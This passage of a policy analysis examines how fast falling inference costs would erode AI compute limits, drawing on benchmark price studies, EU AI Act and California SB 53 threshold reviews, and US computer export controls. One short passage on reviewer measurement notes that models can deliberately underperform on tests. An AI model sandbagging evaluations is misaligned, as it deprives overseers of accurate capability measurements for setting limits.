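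A cap on inference encourages developers to move compute into training, which the cap does not cover, almost regardless of how many tasks the model will perform. A developer who may not run 230 attempts has a reason to train until 45 are enough, even if customers need the result only a few times.

The contest has the same loophole, because it limits only the final run. The 2025 winners, two NVIDIA researchers, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model in advance, relying heavily on synthetic puzzles. The $0.20 per puzzle does not include that preparation.

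Large developers can do this on a far greater scale. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) outlines how a model could repeatedly generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the model would need little or no search to solve a similar one. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps by accident. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours.

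### Tasks without a cheap checker

Search in the contest depends on a quick test of each candidate. *ARC-AGI-3* states that automating a field with current reasoning models requires a model that knows enough about the field and an exact measure of correctness. Software often meets the second condition, since a program either runs as intended or does not. Checking a new laboratory procedure may take days and use up materials, so a thousand candidates are of little use to someone who can test only five. Better search should therefore erode a limit meant to cover such work more slowly, although better models would still erode it.

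Specialised solvers also transfer badly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game when working inside software hand-written for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Poetiq says its ARC solver is specialised but the system that built it is meant for general use. If so, the cost of building a solver for each new kind of task will also fall, and a user who wants a single dangerous ability within a compute limit would need only a solver for that kind of task.

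## How fast the needed compute falls: the MIT record of benchmark prices

Shorter reasoning chains, smaller models and better search all make a benchmark cheaper to run, so the price of reaching a given score reflects their combined effect. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that this price fell roughly five to ten times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. At that rate, a limit set at a tenth of the compute an ability needs today would block that ability for about two years, with a statistical uncertainty range of 14 months to more than five years.

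### Pricing a benchmark run

The MIT researchers first published the paper in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They calculated the cost of a run by multiplying the number of tokens a model used on a test, which Epoch AI records, by the price per token. They took past prices from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis's website, using the cheapest provider for each model.

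Counting tokens makes a large difference. If a new model costs half as much per token as an old one but writes four times as many tokens to reach the same score, a run costs twice as much.

The record covers three tests. GPQA-Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models (a model is counted again whenever its price changes). OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice papers for the AIME mathematics competition. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, has only 21 prices for 19 models.

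For each test, the team fitted this equation:

ln(cost of run) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × years

The coefficient *c* gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. On GPQA-Diamond it is about −1.67, so the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The middle term stretches the scale near 100%, where gains are harder, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%.

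The main sample excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. This suits a study of compute limits because their erosion depends on the cheapest capable model. With every model included, the price on GPQA-Diamond falls by a factor of 3.8 per year instead of 5.3.

### Removing competition and cheaper chips

Prices can also fall because providers accept lower profit margins. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues ran the regression again on open-weight models alone. Anyone can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They then multiplied the result by 0.7, assuming that the same hardware performance costs 30% less each year.

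| Test | Yearly fall, all models | Yearly fall, open-weight models | After hardware adjustment | 90% interval after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times | 4.6 times | 3.22 times | 1.54 to 6.75 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 4.7 times | 3.28 times | 1.36 to 7.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | too few models | – | – |

The intervals are so wide that the close agreement between the first two tests is partly luck. The intervals may still be too narrow, because the regression treats several prices for one model as independent observations. For SWE-bench Verified, the unadjusted interval runs from 0.68 to 32, so the data don't rule out a rise in price.

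The method used for the hardware adjustment makes little difference. Its source is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would mean dividing by 1.3 instead of multiplying by 0.7. Dividing would raise the GPQA-Diamond figure from 3.2 to 3.5.

Adjusting for competition lowers the estimate more than adjusting for hardware. On the mathematics test, the price falls by a factor of 11.7 a year with neither adjustment, 8.2 with only the hardware adjustment, and 4.7 when the sample is restricted to open-weight models. The researchers attribute such gaps between the full and open-weight samples to competition, but companies with proprietary models may also have improved their efficiency faster.

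Even the adjusted figure measures FLOP only indirectly. In an earlier LessWrong post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues noted that they count as algorithmic progress some methods that save money without strictly saving FLOP, such as better scheduling and quantization (storing each parameter in fewer bits). The compute that a FLOP limit counts may therefore fall by less than a factor of three per year. They suggested the number of active parameters needed for a given score as a better measure of FLOP, but that number fell at very different rates for stronger and weaker models.

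### Faster falls at higher scores

The rate of decline varies widely around the average, depending on model ability. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA-Diamond scores and tracked the cheapest in each group, the price fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7 in the lowest. These figures include the effects of hardware and competition. The team suggests that developers of stronger models may rely more on distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

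A regulator would probably care most about abilities at the top of the range, where the average rate would overstate how long a limit stays effective. On the mathematics test, $0.10 bought about the same performance as $1.00 had three months earlier. The price on ARC-AGI-1 also fell much faster than average. Even the lowest estimate, 800-fold in 19 months, is almost 70-fold a year.

However, costs do not always fall faster on harder tests. Erol and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that the expected cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2 on the harder AIME 2024.

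In November 2025, open-weight models, which people can use without a provider metering them, made up much of the low and middle parts of the GPQA-Diamond price range. Proprietary models had most of the best scores.

### How long a limit lasts

The lifetime formula, ln *m* / ln *r* years, follows from the fact that after *t* years the requirement has fallen by a factor of *r*ᵗ, so it meets a limit with margin *m* when *r*ᵗ = *m*. The measured rates give these lifetimes:

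| Yearly fall | Twofold margin | Tenfold margin | Hundredfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 times (low end for GPQA-Diamond) | 1.6 years | 5.3 years | 10.7 years |
| 3 times (central estimate) | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6.75 times (high end for GPQA-Diamond) | 0.4 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 times (upper estimate for prices) | 0.3 years | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |

The first three rows are the best available guide for a limit in FLOP. The last row applies to a limit in dollars, which cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also erode.

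Squaring the margin only doubles a limit's lifetime, so a long-lasting limit needs a very large margin. To last five years, a limit needs a margin of *r*⁵, which is about 240 at the central estimate but ranges from 9 to 14,000 across the GPQA-Diamond interval. A limit 14,000 times below the present requirement would apply to so much ordinary use that it could serve only as a light trigger, not as a cap.

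The formula also assumes a smooth decline, whereas prices tend to drop when a new model arrives. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents a price index for AI services from January 2025 to July 2026, and two of its 18 monthly changes account for half of the total fall. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in one of those months, and GPT-5 mini and nano in the other. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. A limit with a calculated life of two years could fail several months earlier or later, depending on when companies release their models.

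### Why other estimates differ

Published estimates of the yearly fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold, largely because they measure different things. The highest come from Epoch AI's study of token prices, in which, according to Zhu, the yearly fall ranges from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the performance level. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes a drop of more than tenfold in the price per token at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025.

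Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Their data start a year later, so they exclude early progress that may have been unusually fast. They also include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Epoch AI has since questioned its own token-price trends because they leave out reasoning models and tasks where longer answers are useful. It also thinks the trends are probably unusually vulnerable to contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training.

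Token prices can even move in the opposite direction to the cost of a task, as they did between o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath.

Epoch AI's newer work tracks the cost of completing tasks. According to Zhu, it finds the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each level of performance. This method comes closest to measuring the compute needed for a fixed capability, but its results are in dollars. In September 2026, Epoch AI announced that the cost had fallen by a factor of 13 per year since 2023. This estimate includes savings from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so it should be higher than the MIT estimate for algorithms alone.

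At the other extreme, Zhu found that the price per token at constant capability fell by only about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7 (95% interval: 1.1 to 2.4). Zhu combined each model's benchmark scores into a single measure of capability, then estimated how the price of a given capability changed across the whole market. The estimate therefore includes many models that a price-conscious user would never choose, and it misses savings from shorter answers.

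Even the lowest token prices fell slowly in Zhu's data. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell by a factor of 1.6 a year, and among the top quarter it fell by a factor of 2.3 a year. The data start in January 2025, so they leave out earlier falls that Epoch AI counts.

The choice of benchmarks changed the result almost as much as the choice of method. Six of the benchmarks that Zhu used to compare older and newer models showed signs of possible contamination. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it cut the estimated yearly fall from 2.4 times to 1.5 times in the version of the index that ignores measurement error in capability. So two sets of benchmarks can agree on which models are better and still give very different estimates of how long a compute limit would remain effective.

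Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which would be more useful for a per-task limit. The paper's first version, from August 2026, reported a result, but Zhu withdrew the result in November because the data could not show whether the price had risen or fallen. Artificial Analysis had counted tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had applied those counts to every earlier month. The data also covered just 14 of the 87 models that mark the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so Zhu could not use them to test that study's figure of 13.

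Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of algorithmic efficiency:

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inference prices on GPQA-Diamond (MIT) | 3.2 times | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models | 2.7 times | 1/6 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1 times | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 2.5 times | 1/6 |

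The pooled average is 0.92 in natural logarithms, or about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It offers little independent support for the MIT figure because that figure makes up half the pool. The other half consists of training estimates, which Tadepalli acknowledges are not the right quantity for inference. Their advantage is that they measure FLOP directly over about a decade.

The table compares the estimates by how long a tenfold margin would last.

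| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Life of a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier study | token price at equal performance | 9 to 900 times | 0.3 to 1.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | cheapest way to complete tasks | 13 times | 0.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | cost of a benchmark run | 5 to 10 times | 1.0 to 1.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 2.1 years |
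| Tadepalli | pooled algorithmic efficiency | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Zhu | token price across the market | 1.7 times | 4.5 years |

A factor of about three is a reasonable working figure for a limit in FLOP, though it comes from two tests and from price data that ends in November 2025. Better figures would require developers or evaluators to publish the compute used in each benchmark run, as Gundlach and colleagues call for. Zhu asks for monthly token counts.

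Epoch AI thinks the rate could slow as models approach the smallest size that still works well. It could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research that makes them efficient. In Tadepalli's model, this feedback makes progress accelerate on its own in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. If *r* rises over time, every lifetime in the table is too long.

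### Rising costs at the frontier

The best models are becoming more expensive to run, even as older abilities become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year across the three tests. The evidence is thin, because each test has only five to seven record-setting results.

Both trends can hold at once. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

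A fixed cap would therefore delay each new ability longer than the last, even as older abilities became cheap enough to fit under it. Suppose a law caps spending at $10 per task when the newest ability costs $100. If prices fall tenfold a year, that ability fits under the cap after one year. If frontier costs triple each year, an ability that first appears two years later costs $900 and takes almost two more years to fit. If frontier costs instead rise 18-fold a year, it costs $32,400 and takes three and a half years.

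This could partly make up for erosion if the regulator wants to slow whatever abilities come next, but not if the regulator set the cap to block a particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon. The calculation also assumes that developers keep building models that exceed the cap, but they could instead train models more heavily so that each task needs less compute.

### The dispute over lasting inference costs

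Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long high inference costs will last. In Epoch AI's summary, Ord argues that progress through more compute will weaken and leave a lasting cost burden, because users pay for the gains of reinforcement learning again on every task.

Ord bases part of his case on two curves in OpenAI's announcement of o1. The score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. Because the second gain is roughly half the first, he estimates that matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He found the later o3 and GPT-5 broadly consistent with this.

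If Ord's ratio is right, a developer forced by a cap to cut inference a hundredfold could make up for it with reinforcement learning only at enormous expense. Epoch AI doubts the ratio because OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. It also cites an experiment, at a much smaller scale, in which an improved training method gained more than twice as much from extra compute as an older one. If OpenAI's training improved by the same factor, 100 times more reinforcement learning would be enough to make up for the lost inference.

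Epoch AI's main objection to Ord's analysis of task costs is that it included only models that were the best available when they came out, so it cannot show how cheap an ability becomes later. In Epoch's example, the first AI system able to reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold each year, the same work costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

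The MIT data show that the price of a fixed score fell quickly, which supports Epoch AI's argument, and that the newest performance keeps costing more, as Ord observed. Epoch AI's argument is more relevant to erosion, because erosion depends on the price of a fixed ability. Ord's concern matters more for the side effects of a cap, since users who want the latest abilities will keep reaching the limit.

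### Larger tasks and heavier spending

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that costs rise for two different reasons: AI systems take on larger tasks, and they spend more compute on tasks of the same size. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and an AI system does a one-hour task for $5. If a later system does a ten-hour task for $50, it still costs 5% of what the person would charge. If it instead spends $50 on a one-hour task that it used to fail, the share rises to 50%.

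Redwood Research counts only the second case as inference scaling, because it brings the system closer to the point where hiring a person is cheaper. The first case can continue for as long as models learn to do longer tasks. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts use invented data, so its view of 2025 remains a conjecture.

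The MIT record provides a partial test because benchmark questions do not get longer. With cost held constant, yearly progress on GPQA-Diamond was about half as large, so much of that progress came with heavier spending on the same questions. Cost explained much less of the progress on the mathematics and software tests. The record also covers the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, which may have brought a one-off jump in spending.

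In a comment below Redwood Research's post, a reader suggests checking whether inference costs double faster than the length of the tasks that models can do. Tadepalli cites measurements by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, in which task length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Task length therefore grows almost sevenfold a year, and costs on the same tasks would have to rise faster than that to show heavier spending relative to human work.

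A per-task limit treats the two cases alike, because both runs in the example cost $50. As models take on longer jobs, more ordinary work will exceed a fixed limit even if the compute per hour of human work stays the same. A regulator could instead set the limit per hour of human work, but someone would then have to estimate how long each task would take a person.

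## Updating a threshold by official review: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

Even a limit set with a tenfold margin probably needs updating within about two years. Two existing laws have officials review a compute threshold, though both thresholds apply to training. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change its figure of 10²⁵ FLOP without a new law, but the Commission does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. California's SB 53 requires only a yearly recommendation to the state legislature. Either procedure might be fast enough to update an inference trigger with a wide margin, but probably not an inference cap with a narrow one.

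### The Commission's power to amend the EU threshold

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue against the classification (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 52*).

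Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold when this is necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The paragraph mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but sets no deadline. The Commission makes the change by delegated act, a measure with which it can alter non-essential parts of a law itself. Article 97 of the Act and the EU's usual practice give these steps:

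| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states | no deadline |
| The public comments on the draft | usually four weeks |
| The Commission adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council | no deadline |
| Parliament or the Council may object | three months, or six if either asks for more time |
| The act is published and enters into force | usually days or weeks |

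Once it has a draft, the Commission therefore needs at least four months, or seven if Parliament or the Council extends the objection period. Parliament and the Council can shorten that period if both declare that they will not object. They can block the act but not amend it.

In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. No amending act seems to have appeared since,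 though if the Commission had adopted one after early September, the objection period could still be running.

The threshold has not changed in the 28 months since the Act entered into force in August 2024. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that rate continued, the largest training runs now use 25 to 43 times as much compute as they did when the Act entered into force.

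The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This makes an outdated training threshold less of a problem, because officials can still regulate an unusually capable small model. However, they have to designate each model separately, and someone has to notice it first.

### What the Joint Research Centre study proposes

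The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, commissioned outside experts to study how the threshold should work. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Their proposals do not represent the Commission's position.

They would first define training computation as any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

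Almost all the counted compute for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is inference. Searching for a move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. The search counts because its results were useful mainly to the program as it was at that moment. The same search doesn't count when the finished program runs it in a match against a customer.

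The study leaves out compute used to produce data that other developers could reuse. The totals for the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 would therefore probably exclude the compute R1 used to generate their 800,000 training examples. The study's definition is narrower than the Act's Recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

Erben and colleagues would have developers estimate the total in two ways. One uses the model:

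training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor is six, rather than the two used for inference, because training also involves calculating how the parameters should change. The other estimate multiplies the chips' peak speed by the running time and by the share of that speed the developer achieved. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so the study takes the geometric mean of the two estimates. If one method gives 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 1.12 × 10²⁵, the mean is 9.5 × 10²⁴ and the model stays just below the EU threshold. Techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total would not need detailed tracking.

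The main argument for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is that officials can examine a limited number of models. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007, and this uncertainty is a reason to review the threshold often. In each review, officials would consider the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and evidence of more efficient algorithms.

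The study considers holding reviews on scheduled dates or having a permanent expert body assess the threshold continuously. With scheduled reviews, companies can time their releases and disclosures around the known dates, and a breakthrough may come just after a review. A permanent body can respond sooner and build up expertise, but developers have less certainty about the rules. The study leans towards the permanent body, although its summary recommends twice-yearly reviews and treats the two as compatible. It also suggests publishing non-binding forecasts of future thresholds to help companies plan.

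Erben and colleagues discuss inference only briefly. They acknowledge that it affects capabilities, but they exclude it from thresholds aimed at model developers because it happens downstream, often outside the developer's control. They leave open whether a combined measure of training and inference might be useful elsewhere.

### California's yearly recommendation

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", those above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Under Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to update three definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. One defines a frontier model, and the other two determine which developers the law covers.

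Under the clause, the department should aim for a definition that applies to models at the frontier of AI development. Developers should be able to tell early and easily whether it covers them, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. The department must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and align its recommendation with any federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of the state law.

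The department's duty ends once it reports to the legislature, which doesn't have to act on the report. The threshold changes only if legislators pass a bill and the governor signs it or lets it become law. An ordinary California bill takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat the matter as urgent.

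California thus has a firmer timetable than the EU for reviewing its threshold, but a weaker means of changing it. The European Commission can change its threshold alone, subject to a veto, but it also decides when a change has become necessary.

### Reasons to lower a threshold and reasons to raise it

Progress in algorithms may call for a lower threshold, since the same ability takes less compute, but Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it can also justify a higher one. They wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Lennart Heim later co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study.

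The right update depends on whether the threshold is meant to follow a given ability or the frontier. Suppose 10²⁵ FLOP marked the frontier at the end of 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a threshold that follows the ability would be 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP three years later. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold that follows the frontier would be 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,700 times higher.

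Heim and Koessler read the EU law as following the frontier, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and sets no fixed date for the comparison. California's clause is explicit about following the frontier. A reviewer under either law would therefore usually raise the threshold and let older abilities drop out of scope. An inference limit meant to block a particular ability would instead need to be lowered as reasoning becomes more efficient.

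Regulatory burden is another reason to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler note that efficient algorithms let more developers, including start-ups and academics, reach a given ability, so rules tied to that ability become more expensive for them and for the regulator. This argument is stronger against lowering the threshold than for raising it, because better algorithms do not make 10²⁵ FLOP cheaper to buy and so need not, by themselves, push more developers over a fixed threshold.

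Cheaper chips do bring more models over the threshold, but they don't change how dangerous a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is. Heim and Koessler suspect that the Act's reference to "increased hardware efficiency" reflects a misunderstanding. A regulator that raises the threshold to exempt the additional models reduces paperwork but accepts more risk.

Risk can also change while ability stays the same. Regulators may learn that the models they cover are harmless, or society may get better at defending itself, for instance if AI helps repair software faster than it helps attack it. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper bound on how fast a threshold needs to fall. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a limit would need to fall by at most a factor of three a year, and by less if defences improve.

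A threshold can be a fixed value that officials revise or a value that moves by rule, such as one-tenth of the compute in the largest known training run. An automatic rule avoids the wait for a decision. Erben and colleagues object that it makes planning harder and gives leading companies a reason to disclose training runs strategically. It would also follow the size of training runs but would not account for improvements in algorithms. Heim and Koessler would let officials override even an automatic value, because no such formula accounts for new knowledge about risk. They think officials should check at least every couple of months whether a fixed value needs to change.

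### An inference limit under the same procedures

The European Commission probably could not create a limit on inference compute per task with its present powers. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions introducing additional thresholds as well as adjusting the existing one. But Article 51 classifies models, whereas a per-task limit would regulate individual uses of them, which is probably more than the non-essential change a delegated act can make. Inference compute could more plausibly become a criterion for designating models. *Article 52*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission amend those criteria by delegated act too. According to LexisNexis, the Commission gave work on systemic-risk criteria a low priority for 2026.

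If a new law set such a limit and relied on one of these procedures to update it, each value would have to last for the interval between reviews plus the time needed to enact its replacement. The table gives the margin this requires at the low, central and high yearly rates of decline from the MIT price record.

| Procedure | Time a value must last | Margin at 1.54 times a year | At 3 times | At 6.75 times |
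|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice-yearly review, four months to enact | 10 months | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Twice-yearly review, a year to enact | 18 months | 1.9 | 5.2 | 18 |
| California: yearly report, a year to legislate | 24 months | 2.4 | 9 | 46 |
| EU threshold, August 2024 to December 2026 | 28 months so far | 2.7 | 13 | 86 |

At the central rate, a twofold margin is too small in all four cases. A tenfold margin lasts through the fastest EU procedure at every rate shown, and barely lasts through California's at the central rate. It would have run out during the 28 months that the EU threshold has stayed unchanged. A 46-fold margin might be acceptable for a trigger, but a cap that low would forbid tasks that use as little as 1/46 of the compute the dangerous ability needs today.

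The number of tokens needed can also drop suddenly, which the averages don't show. Suppose officials had set the limit of 10 million tokens per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in December 2024 and reviewed it every six months. In June 2025 they would have found no released system that matched o3-preview, and so no reason to act. In December they would have found that GPT-5.2 Pro matched it with at most about 830,000 tokens. A new limit at half that amount could have taken effect in April 2026, after about five months in which the old one blocked nothing. By the end of July, DeepSeek V4 Flash needed about 71,000 tokens, so the new limit would have been effective for less than four months.

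Continuous assessment, which Erben and colleagues favour, would have helped only a little. Officials might have noticed Gemini 3 Deep Think in November and started a month earlier, but they would still have needed four months to enact the change. An inference limit would therefore need an emergency procedure under which a new value applies at once and Parliament and the Council can object afterwards. EU law allows this for delegated acts if the parent law provides for it, but the AI Act does not do so for the compute threshold.

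### What a reviewer would have to measure

A training compute threshold needs one number per model, and that number hardly changes after training. The developer already has it, because it paid for the compute, and must report it to the Commission if it exceeds the threshold. The inference compute needed for an ability depends on the model, effort setting and search method, and it can fall long after a model's release, as when someone writes a better search program around the model. A reviewer would have to keep repeating the same tests with the best available combination of the three.

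A reviewer who relied on the notifications required by the AI Act would miss many of the small models that cause much of the erosion. By the formula above, a model with four billion parameters would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers currently use tens of trillions. Qwen3.5-4B, which beat the original R1 in mathematics and science, is therefore almost certainly far below the threshold.

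For each test run, the reviewer would need the score and all three factors of compute per task, including hidden reasoning and discarded attempts. Developers' reports would not be enough, because the method that uses the least compute may come from a third party such as Poetiq.

Testing efficiency costs far less for inference than for training. Erben and colleagues call experiments on the efficiency of frontier training prohibitively expensive and ask whether regulators should fund them. By ARC Prize's figures, running 100 puzzles costs about $2 with V4 Flash and about $1,200 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Tests for a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, would cost more because experts have to design them and judge the answers.

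The reviewer would also depend on companies to show their most efficient systems. Erben and colleagues warn that models can deliberately underperform on tests, and that companies may time their disclosures to influence a threshold. If a cap is based on the lowest compute the reviewer can find, a company gains by keeping a more efficient method secret, because the cap then stays higher than it should. Open-weight models limit this problem, since the reviewer can run them without the developer's cooperation.

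## Limits tied to what is widely available: US export controls on computers and AI models

The United States has updated a compute limit far more often than the EU or California. From the early 1990s it required a licence to export computers above a set speed, and it raised that limit almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002. Officials usually argued that computers that fast were already widely available or soon would be. In January 2025, a US rule applied a similar test to AI models, exempting closed models that were less powerful than the best open model. An availability test suits a limit that has to rise, but officials who applied one to an inference limit that has to fall would often have to give up control of the ability the limit was meant to restrict.

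### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

Fast computers can help a country design nuclear weapons, break codes and manage battles. To control their export, the US Commerce Department rated each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces changes in the export limit, starting from 195 MTOPS in 1992.

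In 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, while Tier 4 countries such as Iran could buy almost nothing. The numerical limit mattered most for Tier 3, which included China, India and Russia. The table gives the general limit up to 1994 and the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 after that. The figures and reasons come from government rules, testimony and reports to Congress.

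| Announced | Limit | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | the old figure was outdated |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | availability and relevance to national security |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | rapid technological change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | makers would soon sell 26,000-MTOPS machines widely |
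| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | no meaningful standard for control existed |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | makers would soon sell 32-processor servers widely |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | wide foreign availability, and a more accurate measure |

Military buyers in Tier 3 had a lower limit until August 2000. The last row uses a new unit, adjusted peak performance. It counts how many trillion 64-bit additions and multiplications a computer can do per second and gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put this unit into US law after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on it. The bureau raised the new limit in 2011, 2012, 2014 and 2016.

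The increases followed hardware progress unevenly. The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half. Chips that double in speed every 18 months would have improved only about threefold in those two and a half years. The August 2000 forecast was based on a chip that reached about 6,100 MTOPS, and the January 2002 increase on one that reached about 6,500. Most of the rise from 28,000 to 190,000 therefore came from counting machines with 32 processors instead of four or eight.

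Congress slowed part of the process with a defence law in November 1997. The law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and they needed a licence if a department such as Defense or Energy objected within ten days. The president could raise this notification level, but the new level took effect only six months after he justified it in a report to Congress.

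The delay made new notification levels outdated almost immediately. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the wait for the 6,500-MTOPS level ended on 1 February 2000, the day the Clinton administration announced that 12,500 MTOPS would replace it. The new level took effect on 14 August, and the administration announced another increase 16 days later. The licence limit could change faster, and in August 2000 it changed immediately. Congress later shortened the wait for notification levels. The export office, then called the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), applied the 190,000-MTOPS limit from 3 March 2002, 60 days after the announcement.

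### How officials tested availability

The Bureau of Export Administration explained its reasoning to Congress in late 1997. It had estimated a "lower boundary of controllability", the speed below which it could not stop computers from spreading. The boundary was between 4,000 and 5,000 MTOPS in 1995, and the bureau expected it to reach 7,000 in 1997. Below that speed, a ban would hurt American exporters and occupy enforcement staff, while foreign buyers could get similar machines from Taiwan, Korea or China.

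The 1997 law required the president's report to cover the availability from other countries of machines between the old and new limits, all the potential military uses of those machines, and the effect of those uses on national security. In practice, officials relied mainly on a market forecast. In August 2000 they asked manufacturers what they would be selling within about six months, expected machines of 26,000 MTOPS, and set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000.

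A limit set this way follows the market rather than any particular military ability. According to an often repeated account, the designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. The limit rose above that level in 1994, and by 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The bureau responded that speeds below 7,000 MTOPS made little difference to weapons design, and that controlling every computer useful for weapons design would mean controlling PCs sold in ordinary shops.

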